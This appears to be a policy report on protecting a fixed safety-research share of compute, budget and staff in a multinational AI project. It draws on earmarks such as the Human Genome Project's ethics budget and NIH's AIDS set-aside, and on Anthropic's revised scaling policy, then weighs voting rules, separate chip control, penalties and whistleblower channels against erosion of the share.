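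Members may also want to decide how their chips are used. The European Future AI Initiative plans to pool public computing capacity, and governments that are used to controlling their own time on EuroHPC machines may expect the same control over the capacity they contribute. If members that supply 30 percent of the chips refused to run safety research on them, the project would have to reserve 14.3 percent of the remaining chips to keep a safety share of 10 percent overall.

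Seconded staff, whose home institutions lend them to the project, cause a similar difficulty. If 60 of the 200 safety researchers were on loan and their governments kept paying them, safety would still have 20 percent of a research staff of 1,000, but only 14.9 percent of the researchers on the project's own payroll. ITER counts seconded staff as contributions in kind, so they at least appear in the accounts. Borrowed researchers could be very useful to a new safety division that can't recruit quickly, but a government might call them home when its own AI institute needed them.

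The treaty could avoid most of these arguments by defining the safety share in hours on a standard chip and in full-time researchers, whoever pays for them. It could also put all donated chips into a common pool, so that donors couldn't choose how their chips are used.

### Compulsory or optional?

If safety research were an optional program, members could underfund it without voting against it. Suppose a project plans to spend €100 million, including €10 million on an optional safety program. If the United States, with a 52 percent share, stayed out of the program and the other members paid their usual shares, the program would get €4.8 million, or 5.1 percent of what the project then spent. A government that stayed out could still say that it supported safety but preferred to fund it at home.

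If safety is funded through a compulsory program, a member can't stop paying for safety unless it stops paying for the whole project. ESA's science program has this protection. However, ESA's members set the size of the compulsory budget by unanimous vote, so a single government can still block an increase. A safety share written as a percentage of the project's whole budget would at least grow with that budget.

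Optional programs let enthusiastic members pay more than their normal share, as Italy did for Vega. A joint AI project could combine a compulsory minimum for safety with an optional program on top. The minimum would have to cover essential work, such as testing each new model, because an optional budget could disappear at the next round of pledges. Members should not be able to count voluntary payments towards the minimum.

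National budgets may still put pressure on the compulsory part. In 2024 the American contribution to ITER took about 30 percent of the US government's fusion research budget. If a government paid for its part of a joint AI project from its AI research budget, safety researchers at home could lose grants to fund those in the project, and they might then oppose the project.

### When a member pays late or leaves

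A contribution can fail to arrive even when a government is willing to pay, as Russia's payments to ITER show. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, auditors warned that its contributions of parts and cash were at risk. Science|Business reports that nobody could yet estimate the possible delay or cost. At the end of 2024, Russia still owed €22.7 million, more than half of its cash contribution for that year. It had sent the money in December, but the bank transfer failed for compliance reasons. The ITER Organization expected to recover the money early in 2025, and Russia kept delivering parts.

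The missing money was about 6 percent of the cash that ITER had requested from all its members for 2024. ITER could wait because it had €545 million in the bank, although some of that was reserved for other purposes. A young AI project that spent its money on chips as fast as it arrived would be less able to wait for late payments.

Suppose such a project plans to spend €100 million: €70 million on chip leases and electricity under fixed contracts, €20 million on capability research and €10 million on safety research. If 6 percent of the income doesn't arrive, the whole €6 million cut falls on research. Cutting both research budgets by 20 percent would leave safety with €8 million, or 8.5 percent of spending. If capability research kept its full €20 million, safety would get €4 million, or 4.3 percent. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the project to fund safety first each quarter.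 Safety would then keep its €10 million, and its share would rise slightly until the missing income arrived.

A member's departure does more lasting damage, particularly if it takes its machines. Suppose a country hosts 40,000 of a project's 400,000 chips, including all 20,000 that the project reserves for safety. If the country leaves, the project loses 10 percent of its compute but all of its safety compute. Restoring the 5 percent share would take 18,000 chips from other uses while members were arguing about money. Spreading the safety chips over at least two countries would reduce this risk, and the treaty could require managers to restore the share within a month.

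Founders can also make it harder for states to leave. Under the rules for ESA's part of Galileo, no participating state could withdraw while the total overrun was below 20 percent of the program's budget. An AI project might pass that threshold quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest training runs will grow 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate costs would exceed a fixed budget by 20 percent in about two and a half months. A similar rule for an AI project would have to allow for planned growth.

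Some governments also limit their liability in advance. The US law authorising American membership of ITER bars the United States from paying for overruns in parts made by other members, and requires that it make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts. If every member of an AI project insisted on similar terms, no member would have to help pay when another country's data centre went over budget. The host would have to cover the overrun, or the project would have to cut its common budget, which would probably fund most safety research.

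## How have fixed shares fared in other public programs?

Governments have often tried to protect one kind of spending by fixing its share of a budget in advance. US legislators and officials have reserved shares of research budgets for the ethics of genetics, AIDS and small companies, and the European Union has promised a share of its whole budget to climate action. In all four cases, other people in the same institutions wanted the money for other work, as capability managers would in a joint AI project.

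### The Human Genome Project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is the closest parallel to a safety share because it paid for the study of its own risks. The idea came from James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He committed 3 to 5 percent of the budget to research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) while answering a reporter's question in 1988, according to Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*. This surprised both scientists and Congress, which had not asked for it. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner, added 3 percent of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing.

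In 1993 Congress required the NIH part of the Human Genome Project to reserve at least 5 percent of its funding for work on the project's ethical and legal issues. *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, lets the director of the genome institute suspend the minimum for a year by certifying to two congressional committees that too few proposals met the standards of peer review. This keeps the institute from having to fund bad research, but the director also runs the programs that would gain the money.

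The institute applies the 5 percent to its grants for outside researchers. ELSI funding grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The program has supported more than 600 projects in 35 years. The Energy Department ended its own ELSI program when the first genome sequence was complete.

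Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, say this work contributed to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, better consent forms and a Supreme Court decision against gene patents. Dolan works at a centre that the program funds, so this is partly an insider's assessment. Many other people also campaigned for the same changes.

### Did the ethics research influence the project?

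The main early criticism, made by Hanna (1995) in *Society's Choices*, was that the program funded researchers but had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. For example, the program's working group recommended three changes to the rules protecting disabled workers, and the responsible agency adopted none of them.

The program was also slow. In September 1990 the working group held a workshop on screening people for the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. The studies it wanted began in 1992. By early 1993 the test had become cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate was over. Hanna expected the studies to add little to policy, but Boyer and McEwen report in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that an NIH conference used the results for its 1997 recommendations, and that two medical associations based their guidelines on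 those recommendations.

Watson may not have wanted the researchers to have much influence. Lori Andrews, who later chaired the working group, reported that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the program, "It kept us from being attacked". But people who had worked closely with Watson on the program told Hanna that he sincerely believed in it.

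Andrews resigned in February 1996, after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. She accused the institute of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins and an Energy Department official then commissioned a review, and the working group no longer existed by 1997. Its successors mostly analysed grants and suggested research priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence. The 5 percent share survived because the law protected the grants but not the working group.

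The program also would not fund a study of the largest question, which was whether the genome project deserved its money. Juengst, who ran the program until 1994, explains that it took the value of genome research for granted. An AI safety division could end up in the same position if it had a generous budget for making the next model safer but no say in whether to train it.

The ethics staff had more influence when they worked on the project's own practical problems. In 1995 it became clear that most of the DNA for the first sequence would come from one person. The scientists at first saw no significant problem, but ethics researchers worried about what would happen if someone identified the donor. Staff and scientists then recruited more donors under new consent rules, although this arguably slowed the work. A private company later announced a sequence based on one well-known scientist's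 DNA and was criticized for it.

Ethics researchers also helped design the HapMap Project, a survey of human genetic variation. They advised on which populations to include and how to label them, and insisted on consulting each community before anyone collected samples. The program had invited proposals on this subject in 2000, so funded researchers were ready to help when HapMap was about to start in 2001. Boyer and McEwen are former directors of the program and have reason to describe it favourably, but they report that the consultations delayed HapMap and frustrated some of its scientists.

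### Ten percent for AIDS research

Around 1990, when most AIDS patients survived for less than a year after diagnosis, NIH and Congress agreed to spend about 10 percent of NIH's budget on the disease, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. NIH's AIDS funding grew from $1.4 billion in 1996 to about $3 billion in 2015. Congressional committees repeated the percentage in the reports that accompany spending bills, but Congress did not put it into law. Congress usually steers NIH through such reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2015).

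NIH's Office of AIDS Research planned the work and set priorities, but many separate institutes spent the money. About half went through institutes that did not focus mainly on infectious disease. In a pilot analysis, NIH staff found that 15 percent of the AIDS grants did not mention HIV or AIDS in their title or abstract, according to a *Science* feature reposted by the Kampala Medical and Public Health Journal (2015). Some of those grants may have funded useful basic research on viruses or the immune system, but institutes that wanted to fund such research anyway had an incentive to call it AIDS research.

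By 2015, critics were asking why AIDS research should get a larger share of NIH funding than diseases that harmed more Americans, such as heart disease. The Treatment Action Group (2015), which campaigns for AIDS research, replied that the AIDS budget had grown because NIH's total budget grew, not because it took money from Alzheimer's disease. This only partly answers the critics, because a fixed 10 percent share also gave AIDS research a tenth of every increase.

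The committees' reports on the 2015 spending bill left out the usual instruction to reserve 10 percent of NIH's budget for AIDS research. In December 2015 Collins, by then the director of NIH, said that no other disease had a guaranteed share and that the case for keeping this one was "not a defensible one", according to a news report reposted by KNUST, a Ghanaian university. NIH also moved $65 million of AIDS grants, only about 2 percent of the AIDS budget, to higher priorities that year, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. NIH evidently thought most of the remaining money was well spent or could not be moved quickly.

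The NIH Office of AIDS Research calls its program one of NIH's most successful investments and credits it with better treatment for people with HIV. The office is judging its own work, though few would dispute that treatment improved enormously. The fixed percentage's contribution is less clear, because public fear might have led Congress to fund the research without one.

### A share for small companies

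Since 1982, US agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on research by outside organisations have had to reserve part of that money for small companies. Eleven agencies now reserve 3.2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*. A smaller program reserves another 0.45 percent for companies that work with research institutions. A senator who supports the two programs said in March that they had awarded more than $77 billion to 33,000 companies, and that every dollar had returned $22 to $33 to the economy (Congressional Record, 2026).

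If that return held for the whole $77 billion, the programs would have added $1.7 to $2.5 trillion to the economy. The figure means little without a comparison with similar companies that won no award. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that ranked just above and just below the cut-off for Energy Department awards. A small first award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, but the larger follow-up awards had much weaker effects. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that the awards largely replaced the companies' own research spending.

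Checking whether a company is small is easier than checking whether its research serves a given purpose, but companies can still exploit the rule. Senator Joni Ernst complained of waste and of large firms crowding out real small businesses, according to the American Institute of Physics. The 2026 law that renewed the programs limits how many applications one company can submit.

The programs' legal authority had expired on 30 September 2025, and agencies stopped making new awards until the president signed that renewal law on 13 April 2026. Agencies with money left at the end of the 2026 budget year may spend it on the programs in 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*. An AI project could not make up for a lapse that way, because unused chip-hours cannot be saved. Its founders could avoid a lapse by keeping the old safety share in force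 until the members agree on a new one.

### Europe's climate target

The European Union promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. It set a target for the whole budget instead of creating a separate climate fund, so the European Commission had to decide how much of the farming, transport and research spending counted toward it. In June 2021 the Commission announced that it had reached 20.1 percent, or €216 billion, according to Agence Europe's *EU’s 2014-2020 budget contribution to climate action was insufficient and overestimated*.

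The European Court of Auditors estimated in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion, a third of the reported total. That left about €144 billion, or 13 percent of the budget.

*EU spending on climate action ‘overstated’ by €72 billion, auditors say* (Simon, 2022) reports that almost €60 billion of the overstatement was in farming. Farm payments made up half of all reported climate spending, yet the auditors found no fall in emissions from farms. They also found that the Commission had counted money that governments might not have spent.

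The European Commission counted 0, 40 or 100 percent of each spending line as climate spending, depending on how much the line was supposed to help the climate. At 40 percent, €10 billion of ordinary farm payments would add €4 billion to the climate total even if no farmer changed anything. If an AI project gave mixed research partial credit towards its safety share, managers could similarly raise the safety total without doing more safety work by finding a small safety benefit in a large capability program.

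The auditors had warned before 2022 that the Commission might be overestimating its climate spending. They published the recount more than a year after the seven-year budget period ended, too late to redirect the money. The target for 2021–2027 rose to 30 percent, although the auditors feared the reporting might still be unreliable, according to EUbusiness. An AI project that discovered a similar gap after seven years would already have trained many generations of models.

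### When the minimum becomes the usual amount

| Earmark | Minimum | Form of the rule | Spending | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics | 5% of the institute's outside grants | Law without an end date | $23.5 million in 2023 | Still running |
| AIDS | About 10% of NIH's budget | Instructions in committee reports | $3 billion in 2015 | NIH dropped it in 2015 |
| Small companies | 3.2% of agencies' outside research | Law that expires | More than $77 billion since 1982, with the smaller program | Lapsed for six months, now runs to 2031 |
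| EU climate action | 20% of the budget | Political promise | €216 billion reported, €144 billion on recount | Target rose to 30% |

Managers tend to treat a required minimum as the right amount. Between 2018 and 2021 the genome institute gave ELSI 5.1 to 5.4 percent of its outside grants, never much more than the law required. In 1991 Watson had suggested that the share might reach 10 percent by 1996. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the working group, asked why it should not be 50 percent. The required small-business share has stayed at 3.2 percent since 2017. House Small Business Committee Democrats (2025) drafted a bill to raise it to 4 and then 5 percent, but the law that passed kept it at 3.2.

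These numbers do not prove that the minimum held spending down, since the genome institute might well have spent less than 5 percent on ethics without it. But founders who set a low safety share as a cautious start should expect it to stay low unless the treaty contains a schedule of increases.

### Relabelling and spending to fill a quota

Relabelling, which means counting existing or unrelated work towards a required share, was worst in the European case. The Commission could reach its target by reclassifying money it already planned to spend, and it measured its own success. The AIDS share had a milder version of the problem because many institutes with other missions split the money. The genome program had its own staff, its own calls for proposals and reviewers from several disciplines, so it was harder to pass off ordinary genetics research as ethics research. An AI project would probably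 have less trouble with relabelling if a safety directorate ran its own budget than if every technical team reported how much of its work was safety research.

A separate budget can still pay for work that nobody needs. Hanna noted that several topics on the ELSI working group's first list had already been studied a lot. A senior NIH official dismissed the program as a subsidy for "self-styled 'ethicists'". The escape clause in the 1993 law was meant to address such doubts. An AI project could have a similar clause for quarters when reviewers find too few good safety proposals, but managers should not be able to give the spare chips to capability teams, because they would then gain from discouraging good proposals.

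### Protection in hard times

A fixed percentage protects a program from competing programs in the same budget, but not from cuts to the whole budget. The genome institute spent $437 million on outside grants in 2021. A 10 percent cut to that spending would have lowered the legal minimum for ELSI from about $21.9 million to $19.7 million.

The percentage also covers only grants, not the other support the program needs. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) describes how the institute lost its communications staff and could not update its website, so ELSI staff had trouble reaching researchers. The advisers urged the institute to tell researchers that funding was still available. In a budget crisis, a safety division could similarly keep its chips but lose the engineers who make them usable.

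The form of the rule seems to affect how long a share lasts. Of the four shares, only ELSI's is set by a permanent law, and it has outlasted the project it was created to study. NIH could drop the AIDS share soon after the committees stopped asking for it. But lasting longer isn't always better, because the AIDS share stayed at 10 percent for years after treatment had transformed the disease.

### How far the comparison goes

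Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. The genome program had a permanent law, a separate budget and outside reviewers, and it was also much smaller than the others, which probably made it easier to tolerate. There is no otherwise identical project without an ethics share to compare it with. Patients and company owners also gave the AIDS and small-business programs powerful support from outside government, which AI safety research may lack.

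The evidence on relabelling is the most useful for an AI project. Relabelling occurred in two very different institutions that both defined the share by the purpose of the spending. AI safety research would be even harder to classify, because a method for making models follow instructions can also make them more capable, whereas a study of genetic discrimination does not make sequencing machines faster.

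The genome case is less informative about how much good a safety share would do. ELSI researchers mostly studied how doctors, employers and insurers would use genetic information, and society had years to act on their findings after the sequence was complete. Safety researchers in an AI project would often need to change the system itself before anyone used it. A study that took five years to influence official recommendations, as the cystic fibrosis work did, would come far too late.

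## What would stop capability-focused factions from eroding the share?

A law has protected the genome project's ethics budget for more than 30 years, but few people in that project badly needed the money for something else. In a joint AI project, managers, ministries, contractors and some member states would all have other uses for the chips reserved for safety.

### Who would want less for safety?

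Program managers have deadlines, and a safety experiment that needs 10,000 chips for a month can hold up a training run. Its benefits may not appear until several models later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a delay of only six weeks "very substantial" in the race between American companies (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

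Defence ministries would want better cyber and military tools, and economic ministries would want growth. Safety research gives them neither in the short run. A defence ministry could also classify its requests for chips, which would make it hard for safety staff to argue against them.

The companies that Forethought's consortium hired could buy equity and share the profits, but they would have no votes. Members could later give one of them the right to sell the technology. Such a company would gain from having a stronger model sooner. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. The contractor's engineers would probably run the cluster too, so they could move chips without asking anyone.

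Some member states would worry most about a rival outside the project. They might support safety research in principle but vote to postpone it whenever the rival seemed to be catching up.

### The case for a smaller share

Capability-focused factions can argue that falling behind is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even Lifland, who wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, would have them resume if talks with China failed, going as slowly as they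 could without losing.

A rigid quota can also waste chips. If a safety division with 20,000 chips could use only 60 percent of them well, the other 8,000 would amount to 70 million chip-hours a year, worth $105 to $210 million. Capability teams, hospitals or schools could use that compute instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, makes a broader case against rigid commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People who think a rule is unreasonable tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Complying with it takes up the time of the staff who care most about safety, and a burdensome rule with small benefits can turn colleagues against safety work in general. For example, Anthropic tried to meet its own security standard by concentrating on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that it neglected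 many duller improvements as a result.

The argument about falling behind is weaker for a project that has far more chips than its rival. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. At equal capability, the lab's 3.5-fold advantage would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could match its rival's research compute with 29 percent of its own (1 ÷ 3.5), or use twice as much as its rival and still have 43 percent left for safety and security.

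Parrack also doubts that rushing saves much time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. And a lead helps little if a rival can steal the model. These points support a generous safety share in a project led by the United States, but they support it less strongly in the European Future AI Initiative, which has no such lead.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

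Anthropic had committed in its policy since 2023 to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, it used the argument about falling behind to justify dropping that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards and moved the more demanding ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

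Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also have been unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

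Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old rule. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, possibly one lasting years. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

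Anthropic could make the change without any outsider's consent. Under the new policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Anthropic revised the policy three more times in the next three months.

Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors were less cautious. They still thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of firm commitments but preferred an open change to a silent breach later. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the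 new policy in October as necessary flexibility.

The old rule did achieve something while its demands were specific and manageable. Karnofsky believes that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and the rule gave them a common goal. A safety share resembles this part of the policy more than the promise to pause, because its cost is known in advance and it doesn't depend on an ambiguous test of danger. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals at relatively low cost. But OpenAI also pledged a specific share, 20 percent, and its managers reportedly refused to provide the chips.

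Anthropic still promises to delay development of a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last as long as needed for the company to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a joint project made the same promise, managers in Forethought's consortium could use a competitor as an excuse not to delay every time China released a better model, which they could hardly do under MAGIC's worldwide ban.

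Nine months after the change, Anthropic slowed down although no rule required it to. Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training phase of its next model from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), but management could move them back just as quickly.

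Outsiders also had trouble judging the pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether it was merely a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Lifland's group estimates that pausing pretraining for six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

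### Shrinking the share without a vote

Managers who want more chips can reduce the safety share without asking for a smaller one, by borrowing chips from the safety teams in an emergency and returning them later. Suppose the safety teams have 20,000 of a project's 400,000 chips, or 5 percent, and lend 10,000 of them for three months before an important release. Their share falls to 2.5 percent. A year later, the capability teams give them 10,000 extra chips for three months in return. If total compute has doubled every six months, the project now has the equivalent of 1.6 million chips. The safety teams therefore get back only 0.6 percent of the project's compute for a quarter after giving up 2.5 percent, even though the number of chip-hours is the same.

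A manager might similarly take the five safety researchers who know the training code best and replace them with five new recruits. The safety division would still have 200 people, but it might have to cancel the experiments that only those five could run.

Safety researchers lose time when they get new models late, even if they keep all their chips. If a new model arrived every two months and a security review kept safety staff from using it for the first month, they would be working on an outdated model half the time. The reviewers might have good reasons for each delay.

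The project can also leave new chips out of the total used to calculate safety's share. If a defence ministry paid for 100,000 extra chips and the project treated them as a separate national program, safety's 20,000 chips would still be 5 percent of the official 400,000 but only 4 percent of the 500,000 in use.

A government can also influence safety staff without changing their budget or formal status. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office. The directors of a joint project's safety division could likewise remain formally independent while taking instructions from the project's largest member.

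### Votes in Forethought's consortium

In Forethought's design, the United States could use its 52 percent of the votes to cut the safety share openly, because neither version of the list of major decisions includes budgets. The main proposal lists alignment targets, model weight releases and deployment. The draft treaty adds others, including treaty amendments and enforcement.

Adding budgets to the list of major decisions would help, though how much depends on which voting rule applies. In the main proposal, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States and the other eight founders would together hold 67 percent, just above the 66.7 percent required. If the eight held equal shares of their 15 percent, losing any one would leave 65.1 percent,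 and the United States would then need votes from countries that joined later.

The draft also doesn't settle how to count equity that carries no votes. Companies can buy part of the 23 percent set aside for later investors, but they can't vote. Forethought gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, which implies the voting total includes all equity, even equity without votes. If the total included only equity that carried votes, the founders would be the only voters at the start, and the United States would have 52 ÷ 67, or 77.6 percent. It could then make every major decision alone under the draft treaty until other countries together held more than 26 points of equity.

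| Rule for changing the safety share | Could the United States cut it alone? | Support it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Budget as an ordinary decision | Yes | None |
| Major decision under the draft treaty, counting all equity | No | Another 14.7 percent of the votes |
| Major decision under the draft treaty, counting only voting equity | Yes, at first | None until other countries hold more than 26 points |
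| Major decision under the main proposal | No | Five other founders, and two thirds of the votes |

The founders' condition is therefore the better protection, and it should be in the treaty itself. It would let any four founders block a cut to the safety share, however the votes were counted. If the original treaty has no safety share, though, the United States could use the same rule to block any attempt to add one.

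Enforcement is also a major decision, so if American officials backed a manager who had taken chips reserved for safety, the other members could not impose a penalty without American votes. They would still have some leverage, because deployment needs a two-thirds majority too. If the two-thirds were calculated from all equity, the other founders could block a new model until the chips were returned, as long as the United States couldn't get 14.7 percent of the votes from later members. The other founders would have to go without the model in the meantime.

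### Seven means of defence

| Defence | What it would stop | What it would cost | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause | Cuts by managers or in an ordinary budget | Slower changes when the evidence changes | Members with enough votes to amend the treaty |
| Supermajority for budgets | A cut by one large member | Slower decisions, including decisions to raise the share | The same members, by changing the voting rule |
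| Separate appropriation | Managers spending safety money on other work | Another budget to negotiate | A national parliament that stops paying |
| Chips under separate control | Informal loans and reassignments | Some idle chips and another site to secure | The host government, or members who don't replace old chips |
| Automatic cuts to capability compute | Breaches that benefit capability teams | Penalties for honest mistakes | Whoever runs the scheduler or defines a breach |
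| Protected tenure | Dismissal of a safety director who objects | Difficulty removing a bad director | Members who take powers away from the post |
| Whistleblowing | Breaches that staff see and auditors miss | False alarms and leaks of secrets | Managers who retaliate, or governments that classify the complaint |

A treaty clause would have to set the percentage and also address the ways the share could quietly erode. It could count every chip the project uses, whoever pays for it, and require teams that borrow safety's compute to repay it as a share of current compute. In the earlier example, the capability teams would then owe safety 2.5 percent of compute for three months. Repaying that a year later would take 40,000 chips instead of 10,000. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner,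 so the clause should stay in force until they agree on a new one.

A separate appropriation would let member governments fund the safety directorate directly, so it could hire people and buy outside services without the project managers' permission. But money alone would not get it time on the project's cluster, so it would also need a guaranteed place in the queue or its own machines.

Half of the consortium's chips would be outside the United States. The founders could put the safety chips there and have the safety directorate run the scheduler, so that capability managers could borrow those chips only with the directorate's consent. The project would have to copy its newest models to this second site, which would give thieves another target. The site would also need regular deliveries of new chips, or safety's share would shrink as the project grew.

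Forethought proposes stronger physical controls against a worse breach, in which the United States seizes the whole project. Each of the nine founders would have access to the kill switches and, if the technology allowed it, would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which would take six founders to decrypt. But a government is unlikely to shut down every data centre because safety's share has slipped from 5 percent to 4.

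An automatic penalty could be small enough to use. Suppose capability research has 50 percent of compute, safety should have 5 percent, and auditors find that safety got only 4 percent last quarter. If capability teams only had to return the missing percentage point, they would have had the use of it for a quarter without penalty. If they lost three points, they would have 47 percent in the next quarter, a 6 percent cut in their compute. Safety would get one of those points and users the other two. The scheduler could apply the cut without a vote, so no member could veto it. Managers would put more effort into disputing the auditors' findings, and safety teams might run pointless jobs to avoid setting off the penalty. The rule should therefore excuse hardware failures and let the directorate formally return chips it can't use, which should go to users and not to capability teams.

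A fixed term would protect a safety director who refused to lend chips, especially if dismissal required six founding members to agree. It would not protect the director's staff or prevent informal instructions like those in the American case. The project could require anyone outside the directorate to put instructions to it in writing, with copies to every founding member. The director's own government should also have to promise not to recall them before the term ends.

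Whistleblowers could report what auditors miss, such as a capability job running under a safety label. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel that must resolve complaints rather than just record them, with a representative who speaks for complainants so they can stay anonymous. She also suggests widening American legal protection, which in some cases applies only if there is a "substantial and specific danger". An employee who found 2,000 safety chips doing capability work would struggle to prove such a danger. Under her alternative, the employee would only need to reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. American law might not protect staff in Germany or Japan, so a joint project would need its own guarantee of protection.

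Under Anthropic's policy, staff can choose who receives a report, and if the report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. A joint project could similarly let staff report to any founding government, with secret details going only to people with clearance.

### Lowering the share openly

People who want the chips reserved for safety will sometimes have a good reason, such as a cyberattack that the project's models could help stop. If the rules allow no exceptions, managers will probably take the chips anyway and hide it. The treaty could instead let six founders lower the share for up to 90 days, after publishing their reasons and an outside estimate of the danger. At the end of each such period, the share would return to its old level unless they voted to lower it again, so restoring it would not require a vote.
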